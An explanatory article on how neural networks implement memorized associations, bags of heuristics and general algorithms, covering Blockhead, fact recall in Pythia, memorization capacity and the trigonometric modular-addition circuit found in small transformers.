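# Memorized associations, bags of heuristics and general algorithms inside neural networks

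## Lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms, and how researchers look inside a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights. During training, an optimization procedure adjusts the weights, example after example, until the outputs fit. Nobody specifies the method the trained network uses, and the training examples do not determine it, because very different methods can give the same output on every example. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method from the weights and the network's internal activity.

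Researchers have found three broad kinds of learned computation in neural networks. A stored association is a link in the weights from one particular input, such as a person's name, to one particular output, such as a profession. A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and makes certain outputs more likely. When the effects of many heuristics simply add up, with no single procedure organizing them, researchers call them a bag of heuristics. A general algorithm is a compact procedure that gives the right output across a whole domain, including cases that never occurred in training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one language model can contain all three kinds and use several at once on a single task.

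### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large team listing every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, and storing the list in the machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored string that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on. The machine would converse sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block argued that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Later writers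 named it Blockhead.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. For the study of networks, the more important part of his argument is the narrower claim that any finite pattern of behaviour could come from a lookup table, which lists an output for each input and computes nothing beyond finding the right entry. The mechanism therefore cannot be identified from behaviour alone.

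The obvious objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, allows a hundred per conversation and arrives at 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that any logically possible counterexample refutes a claim about the concept of intelligence, whether or not anyone could build it. That seems right about the concept, but size still matters to researchers who study actual networks. A full table for a rich task would not fit on any hardware, so a physical system that handles the task must save space somehow, and researchers can investigate how. Block also sketched a smaller hybrid, with a modest number of stored conversation trees plus a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which spotted keywords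 such as "father" and returned a stock reply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats Blockhead as a null hypothesis about language models, which evidence about their workings may refute.

### One task, three mechanisms

Addition modulo 113 is a small enough task to show all three kinds of mechanism. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 gives 126, which becomes 13. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 30% of the possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

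A lookup table for the task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each ordered pair. In a network, each entry would be a stored association from a pair to its answer. A table of only the training pairs would have about 3,830 entries. It would have no answers for the other 8,900 or so pairs, where a random guess is right about one time in 113.

A bag of heuristics combines rules that each narrow down the answer. For 55 + 71, one rule might respond to any number in the fifties paired with any number in the seventies. The total must then lie between 120 and 138, so the rule raises the scores of all answers between 7 and 25, the range left after subtracting 113. A last-digit rule responds to a 5 and a 1. The total ends in 6, so the answer ends in 3 after the subtraction, which leaves 13 and 23. A parity rule might recognize that two odd numbers with a total above 112 give an odd answer. It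 adds nothing new here, and such redundancy is common when nothing organizes the rules. A finer range rule, for a number from 55 to 59 with one from 70 to 74, favours answers from 12 to 20, so 13 gets the highest score. A few hundred such rules could cover most of the 12,769 pairs, but they would fail on some groups of pairs. For example, a number in the forties plus one in the sixties gives a total between 100 and 118, so a rule that coarse cannot determine whether to subtract 113. The answer to 44 + 68 is 112, while the answer to 45 + 68 is 0. Beckmann and Queloz report similar parity, last-digit and range mechanisms in language models that do ordinary addition.

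A general algorithm handles every pair of numbers the same way. The schoolbook algorithm adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned a different one, which turns the numbers into angles and uses trigonometry to add the angles.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) holds that an algorithm should give a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. A network's weights and multiplications amount to a definite procedure, but a complete listing of its matrices does not meet this standard. The paper makes the idea precise with a function f that limits the length of the description. A program P admits an "f-succinct" algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). "Add, then take the remainder" is a short and accurate description of what the 12,769-entry table outputs, but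 the table does not implement that algorithm, because no part of it performs addition.

### Four marks of a table-like mechanism

Four properties separate the table from the schoolbook procedure, and a mechanism is table-like to the extent that it has them.

1. **Its parts grow in number with the cases.** A change of modulus from 113 to 227 takes the table from 12,769 entries to 51,529. In the schoolbook procedure it changes one constant.
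2. **Each part serves one case or a few.** Without its entry for 55 and 71, the table loses one answer. Without its subtraction step, the procedure gets 6,328 pairs wrong at once.
3. **It has no reusable intermediate quantities.** The procedure reaches 126 on the way to 13, and it would reach the same 126 from 60 + 66. The table goes from pair to answer with nothing in between.
4. **It fails outside the stored cases.** A table of the training pairs has no answer for a new pair.

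The difference between a lookup table and an algorithm is a matter of degree. This is easy to see in hardware, where engineers design the mechanism themselves. A chip that multiplies by a constant can store the product for every possible input. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (2026) discusses methods that split such a table into a small table of initial values and a small table of offsets. For example, a plain table for multiplying the inputs 0 to 99 by 7 has 100 entries. A split version could store ten initial values (0, 70, 140, ..., 630) and ten offsets (0, 7, 14, ..., 63), and find 7 × 46 by adding 280 and 42. It needs only 20 entries, uses each one for ten inputs, and produces intermediate values before the answer. Long multiplication similarly combines entries from a memorized times table, and few people would call it looking up the answer.

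Small tables can even make up a whole network. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) describes a heart-rhythm classifier made of layers of tables, each of which takes a few yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output. A table with N inputs needs 2^N entries, so a single table that determines whether an odd number of 36 inputs are "yes" would need about 69 billion. Six tables could instead handle six inputs each, with a seventh to combine their outputs, for a total of 448 entries. Whether this arrangement counts as a set of lookup tables or as a general algorithm depends on whether one describes the individual tables or the whole network.

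A mechanism that only stores cases can still pass a test on cases it never stored. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that store input-output pairs and retrieve the output when the input returns. One test used short user requests, each belonging to one of 150 categories. When the code for a request depended on its words, so that similar requests had similar codes, the network put 58% of new requests in the right category. When the researchers gave each request a random code instead, accuracy on new requests fell to 0.8%, about chance, although recall of stored requests stayed far above chance. The storage rule was the same in both conditions, so the ability to handle new requests came entirely from the encoding.

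The modular-addition networks are also a mixed case. They represent each of the 113 numbers as a separate symbol with its own row of learned weights, which is a lookup table with 113 rows instead of 12,769. They have no symbol for 113 or anything larger, so their general algorithm cannot handle those numbers. A complete table of all 12,769 pairs, by contrast, never fails within the task. Testing for failure outside the stored cases is therefore informative only when the test's designer has held some cases back and specified the full domain.

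### The parts of a transformer

Current language models, and many of the smaller networks that researchers take apart, are transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

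Two kinds of layer alternate. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues stress that this job has two separable parts. Some of a head's weights determine which positions it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them and how it writes the copy at the destination. In the modular-addition network, the input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. The answer has to appear at the equals sign, and only attention can bring the two numbers there.

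MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward layers) work on each position separately. They consist of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of weights. An input pattern *k* determines what the neuron responds to, and an output vector *v* is what it adds to the residual stream when it fires. If *x* is the residual stream as the layer reads it, the layer's output, leaving aside a constant, is

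$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron whose input pattern matches *x* strongly adds a large multiple of its output vector, and a neuron with no match adds nothing.

This looks much like a table, with *k* as the address of an entry and *v* as its content. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the resemblance on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in the thirteenth to text that ended partway through a range of times, and one in the last to text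 about television shows.

The output side fits a lookup table less well. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual neuron in it. These layers add up hundreds of partial contributions, which is closer to a bag of heuristics than to a lookup that returns one entry. The same equation also describes the MLP neurons in the modular-addition network, which carry out steps of a general algorithm. The architecture is therefore compatible with all three kinds of mechanism, and the difference lies in the trained weights.

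Researchers must also choose which units to analyze. A network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts, so many researchers prefer sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active "features" from a very large set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons give an equally sparse description. The choice of unit can affect whether a network appears to use a lookup table. One sign of a lookup table is that each part serves few cases, which can be true of the features but not the neurons, or the reverse.

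### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers usually study a network's internals to find a circuit, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) defines as the subset of a network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on a task. Researchers have one main way of reading the activity inside a network and several ways of interfering with it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations using learned weights, adds a constant and checks whether the result is positive. Beckmann and Queloz describe a set of 64 probes, one for each square of an Othello board, applied to a network trained only on lists of moves. Each probe read whether its square was empty, held a disc of the player to move or held one of the opponent's.

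A probe trained on texts about politicians may detect politics in general, or people, unless the contrasting examples rule that out. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate simulation. Someone who knows about jet streams could train a classifier to find them in the simulation's numbers, even if no variable in the program represents a jet stream. The same problem arises with a lookup table. Each entry in the modular-addition table belongs to one pair, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could recover the pair's total, its parity or its last digit from which entry is active, even though the table computes none of them. To show that a network uses a reusable intermediate quantity, the property that most clearly distinguishes an algorithm from a table, researchers therefore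 have to change the activations as well as read them.

In ablation, the crudest kind of intervention, researchers remove part of a network or replace its activity with an average, then measure what the network can no longer do. Nanda and colleagues ablated the few wave frequencies that their network's trigonometric method relied on, and performance fell to chance. When they ablated the other 95% of frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. Researchers can also erase information that a probe has found. Language models carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural, and Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased it from a model's activations. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been using that information.

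An ablation with no visible effect is harder to interpret. It can mean that the removed part wasn't contributing, or that other parts made up for its loss. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize that language models often run several mechanisms for one task in parallel, so when one is removed, the others may be enough to keep the output the same.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity at one place from one run into the other, and watches how the output changes. Suppose the first run has the input 55 + 71 and the second has 20 + 71. If copying activity from the second run into the first changes the answer from 126 to 91, the copied activity carries the first number, and later parts of the network depend on it. Because the copied values come from a normal run, patching is less likely than removing activity outright to push the network into a state it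 never otherwise enters. But this result doesn't show how the later layers turn 20 and 71 into 91, because a stored table and an addition procedure would respond to the swap in the same way.

Researchers can also change values inside a network to ones they choose. In the Othello network, they changed the internal record of a disc from black to white, and the network began to output moves that were legal only on the altered board. A lookup table that mapped lists of moves directly to replies would have had no such record to change.

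## How networks store individual facts and examples

Training a network on a task with no rule to find shows whether it can memorize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every picture in a training set with a random one, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. They trained standard image-recognition networks on these labels without changing any settings. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned the assigned label of every training picture. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, about chance for ten categories, compared with 85.75% when it trained on the true labels. On a larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from a thousand categories.

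*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this matters for theories of learning. In the classical account, a model does well on new data because the set of functions it can represent is too small to memorize noise. These networks can memorize noise, yet they still do well on new data when the labels are true. They can also do both at once. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks fitted all the labels, true and random, and accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

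Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very small network can store any labelling of *n* examples. If each example is a list of *d* numbers, 2*n* + *d* weights are enough:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x - b_j)$$

The *d* weights in *a* map each example to a point on a line. Each of the *n* neurons has a threshold *b* just before a different example, and it fires for every example beyond that threshold. The first example activates only the first neuron, so its label determines that neuron's output weight *w*. The second example activates the first two neurons, so the second output weight can correct for the first neuron's contribution, and each later weight does the same for the neurons before it. Like a lookup table, the network needs one neuron per example, but its neurons are not separate entries, because the answer for the last example depends on all of them.

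### From a name to a fact

Language models face a similar problem when they learn facts about people. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" indicates basketball. In *Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind study, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

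To recall that Michael Jordan played basketball, the model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", which are separate tokens. Attention heads in the first two layers copy the first name to the position of the surname, where the residual stream then holds roughly the sum of two vectors, one for each name. Five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons then look up the sport by turning this sum into a vector from which a simple probe can read it. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs "basketball". When isolated from the rest of the model, the five MLP layers still gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set.

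Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers act as key-value memories. In this view, a neuron that stored Michael Jordan's sport would need to respond only when his first name and surname appear together. One neuron can in principle do this by computing ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael, *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. When active, the neuron would add a vector representing "basketball" to the residual stream.

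Some neurons come close to such an entry. Geva and colleagues found one in the last layer of their model whose output vector favoured the word "line". Of the 50 passages that activated it most, 84% continued with that word, as in "ship of the line". Such neurons were rare. The researchers compared each neuron's favoured word with the word that followed its most activating passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched for at most about 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, which is still thousands of times the rate for random words. Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons might hold very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value reading to interpret individual neurons.

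The Google DeepMind team tested whether Pythia stores athletes in this direct way, with neurons that each recognize certain full names and add everything the model knows about those people. The evidence went against it:

- Neurons that worked directly from the names would not need results from earlier MLP layers. When the researchers cut the connections between the five layers, performance dropped, especially when they cut those from the first.
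- Ablating a neuron that supplied every fact about Jordan should damage all those facts together. The team checked nine facts, and the effects of ablation were almost unrelated from one fact to another. The one exception was a pair of years, the NBA draft of 1984 and the Olympics of 1992.
- Neurons that passed the sport on to later layers did respond to particular combinations of first name and surname. But typically only about 23% of this response arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had already computed the rest.

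A second hypothesis was that early layers give each full name a code unrelated to the code of any other name, and later layers match the codes to sports. Such codes would let a later neuron fire for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A neuron can't do this if it only adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname and fires when the total is above some threshold. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four scores add up to more than twice the threshold. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same four scores between them, so the neuron must fire for at least one of them too.

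The evidence for the second hypothesis was mixed. The outputs of most of the five layers were 60% to 70% of the way to losing this additive structure. But when a probe was trained on some athletes and tested on others, its accuracy at predicting their sports rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the early layers only assigned arbitrary codes, accuracy should have stayed at chance until the matching began. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and thought a looser version might be partly true but very hard to test.

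One neuron fired more for baseball players than for other athletes. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it fired more strongly for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Ablating it made the model clearly worse at predicting baseball. The neuron responded to many athletes, and also to the unrelated word "External" in "External links". The model relied on many neurons to identify any one athlete's sport.

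Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, build MLPs that store a chosen set of facts. This can show how an MLP could store facts, but they acknowledge that it is still unclear how trained language models store them.

### Why pure memorization may resist explanation

After failing to find a mechanism, the Google DeepMind team argued that there may be little more to find. A circuit explanation normally gives a series of steps with meaningful intermediate results, such as the total 126 that many pairs of numbers share in modular addition. The team calls such a shared property a macrofeature. A microfeature applies to only one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan".

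The team defines pure memorization as a task in which earlier examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Such a task has no useful macrofeatures to start from, because a learner could use one to make better guesses about new cases. The intermediate results must therefore be either irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. One can always describe a neuron by listing its response to every athlete, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and describe the network as a sum of such lists, which is just a lookup table. The team argues that no better description exists for pure memorization.

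The argument seems right for tasks that fit its definition, but many real tasks fit it only partly. English plurals mostly follow a rule, but a model has to memorize exceptions such as "children". A probe that sees only an athlete's surname can predict the sport better than an uninformed guess, so even these names are not entirely arbitrary. The team calls such cases memorization with rules of thumb, and expects to find meaningful intermediate results for the part that the rules cover.

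The argument also allows other kinds of explanation. For example, the neurons might act as thousands of weak, independent classifiers whose outputs add up. Showing this would reveal something about how the lookup works, even if no single neuron had an interpretable meaning. In practice, though, for every such hypothesis the team ruled out, several similar ones remained.

### How much a network can memorize

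A network that stores unrelated facts should eventually run out of room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits, and there is no pattern that could shorten the description.

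A trained model can shorten the encoding of a sequence it has memorized. A standard compression method uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model assigns probability *p*. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, the token takes 2 bits instead of the 11 it would take without the model, so the model has memorized 9 bits about it. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over a whole dataset and repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then leveled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity.

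The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter (a trained number, such as a weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the networks used little of the extra precision for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that store the most data.

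Other experiments give different numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this type of measurement on another family of small transformers and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits, which they obtained using made-up facts. The constant evidently depends on the network, the training and the data. Across the experiments, though, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as it would for a table.

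Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues had to separate memorization from general knowledge of language. They counted only the bits that a model saved when compressing a text beyond what a stronger reference model could save on the same text. Models mostly memorized datasets that fit within their capacity. When a dataset exceeded that capacity, models memorized less of individual passages and began to predict new text better. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. This is one way models move from memorization to more general methods, though small networks can also do so while training on a fixed set of examples.

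The same experiments show that reproducing a training passage is weak evidence of memorization. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Models trained on very large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so general knowledge of language was enough to explain their successes.

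Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth the size of the text. The comparison is rough, because the bits-per-parameter figure comes from much smaller models and text compresses well. Even so, the model could not hold more than a small part of its training text word for word.

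### Removing the weights that memorize

Language models can recite some passages exactly. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove much of this ability while leaving others in place. The method uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The curvature of the loss in a given direction describes how sharply the loss rises as small changes to the weights in that direction get larger.

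A direction that matters for one memorized passage can have very high curvature for that passage and almost none for other inputs. For example, if its curvature is 100 for one input in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all thousand inputs averages 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore tends to put shared mechanisms at the top and memorized examples at the bottom.

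The exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it. They split each MLP weight matrix into components, each of which reads one direction of the layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. A component's estimated curvature is

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

where *μ* measures how strongly typical inputs vary along the input direction, and *λ* measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available language model, they kept the components with the highest values until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

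Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a test set of memorized passages. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, which had played no part in tuning the method, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy after the edit |
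|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find answers in a text, but it was worse at recalling facts from its weights. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy on questions about the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on questions about the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The model may store common facts in more widely shared weights. The difference could also be an effect of the averaging, since a link that serves a single fact will have a higher average curvature if that fact comes up often.

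The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. The edit may have removed stored digit sums, or it may have damaged a precise mechanism that only arithmetic uses. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low average curvature cannot distinguish these possibilities. Low curvature indicates that few inputs depend on a component, which suggests a table-like mechanism but does not prove one.

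The method gave its clearest result on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Evidently the network had also learned a general way to recognize these pictures, but the memorized labels had been overriding it.

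### Stored links that form a map

Many facts share people, places or things, so a network can organize them in a way that it can't organize unrelated facts. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a network memorizes the links of a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines. It distinguishes two ways to store the links, both of which represent each node *u* by a vector Φ(*u*), its embedding.

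In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to each other, and a separate weight matrix *W* holds the links. The score for going from *u* to *v* is

$$\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)\ \text{linked}} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top$$

Different embeddings barely overlap, so the score is high only if the sum contains a term for that exact link, which makes the matrix a lookup table.

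In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the links. In the simplest case, the score is Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*), which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Suppose the links are A–B, B–C and C–D. A network can place the four nodes in order along a curve, so that A is closer to C than to D. No training example contains this information, because none mentions A and C together.

To test for geometric memory, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph shaped like a hub with many separate spokes of equal length. The networks memorized every link. For 75% of the spokes, they also learned to output the node next to the hub when given the tip node. The researchers then tested them on the other spokes. A network with only a lookup table would have to trace the links back from the tip one at a time, in as many as ten steps. Training gave no feedback on the intermediate steps, and such chains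 should be extremely hard to learn. Yet the networks did far better than chance, with perfect accuracy in some cases, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The networks had learned similar embeddings for the nodes of each spoke, so they only needed to find the hub's neighbour that was most similar to the tip.

The same clusters appeared in networks that had trained only on single links, so the questions about spokes had not caused them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also ruled out several other obvious explanations. The networks had room for a lookup table, since they could still fit small graphs when the researchers froze the embeddings. A lookup table was also quicker to learn. On one small graph, it formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry was not much more compact either, because a lookup table for graphs like these takes at most about twice as much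 information. In a simpler two-layer network, the researchers showed that training favours the large-scale structure of the graph. But that network cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so the result does not explain why networks learn the geometry when they could learn either.

These results limit the argument that memorized facts have no meaningful intermediate representation. The networks formed a representation of which nodes belong together, even though no link in the graph can be predicted from the others. However, the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative view is sufficient for unrelated facts. The facts about athletes are close to that case.

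### How far this storage resembles a table

A model has to learn each fact separately, like filling in entries in a table. Learning Michael Jordan's sport does not teach it Tim Duncan's. But unlike table entries, many facts in a network depend on the same neurons, so changing one fact can affect others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric storage in particular makes it harder to edit or delete a single fact.

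A table indexed by text would also need a separate entry for every way of asking about something. Language models avoid much of this repetition. Templeton and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The feature became active for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for text in several languages and for pictures. When the researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by writing that it was the bridge.

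A shared feature like this saves a lot of space. Suppose there are 500 ways to refer to the bridge and the model stores 20 facts about it. A table of questions and answers would need 500 × 20 = 10,000 entries. With a shared feature, the model needs 500 links from descriptions to the feature and 20 from the feature to facts, or 520 in all. Once the model learns to link a new description to the feature, it can also use that description to retrieve all 20 facts, even if they never appeared together in training.

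Finally, a transformer differs from a lookup table in that it recalls a fact as a vector for later layers to use, rather than as a finished answer. In Pythia, this vector encodes the athlete's sport by the seventh of 32 layers, and the remaining layers can select it, ignore it or combine it with other information. Combining facts takes further learning. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers stored individual facts early in training and only learned to chain two of them much later.

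## How small networks learn a general method for modular addition

A network has to memorize which sport each athlete plays, because no rule connects names to sports. Modular addition does follow a rule, but a network could still memorize the answers. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Going by the sizes of its matrices, it has about 227,000 weights. The complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers and takes about 6.8 bits to specify, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the lowest of the capacity estimates, the network could store about twice that much, so its size does not rule out a lookup table.

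The network evidently answered every pair outside its training data correctly, which rules out a table of the training pairs. Its average loss on these 8,900 or so pairs was 0.00000024. The loss for one pair is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A mistake means that *p* is at most 1/2, so a single mistake would have pushed the average above 0.00007. To find out how the network got its answers, Nanda and colleagues had to work out what its weights compute.

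### Turning numbers into angles

On a clock face, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The 10 is 300° clockwise from the top, and five hours add 150°. The total, 450°, is the same direction as 90°, where the 3 is. Adding angles handles the wrap-around. The network does the same with 113 positions instead of 12, and it uses several circles at once.

Each circle has a frequency *k*, and adding 1 to a number moves it *k*/113 of the way around the circle. The number *a* is at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its calculation has four steps, shown here for 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113.

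1. **Look up the angles.** The network's embedding matrix has a row for each number, which supplies the sine and cosine of that number's angle at each frequency. At frequency 14, the number 50 is 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn from the start. Six full turns take up 678 of them and leave 22, so 50 sits at 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°. In the same way, 80 sits at 103/113 of a turn, or 328.1°. The cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80.

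2. **Add the angles by multiplying.** Write α for the angle of *a* and β for the angle of *b*. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

For 50 and 80, these are 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°. That angle is 12/113 of a turn, which is the position of 17 on this circle.

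3. **Compare the result with every candidate.** For each *c* from 0 to 112, a third identity combines the two results with the cosine and sine of *c*'s own angle. This gives cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other candidate.

4. **Add up the frequencies.** The final score of each candidate is

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

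 and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

The table shows the scores of the right answer and three wrong ones, with equal weight for all five frequencies. (The trained network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
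| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The right answer, 17, scores much higher than its neighbour 18. The only numbers tied for the next-highest score are 1 and 33, which are both 16 away from 17.

### Why one circle is not enough

A single frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, because only the right answer scores exactly 1. But at frequency 1, the numbers 17 and 18 are only 3.2° apart, so 17 scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998. The network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. To make 17 a hundred times as probable as 18, it would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000, and any small error in the calculation would outweigh the difference. With the five frequencies together, multiplying by about 2 makes 17 a hundred times as probable as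 its closest competitor.

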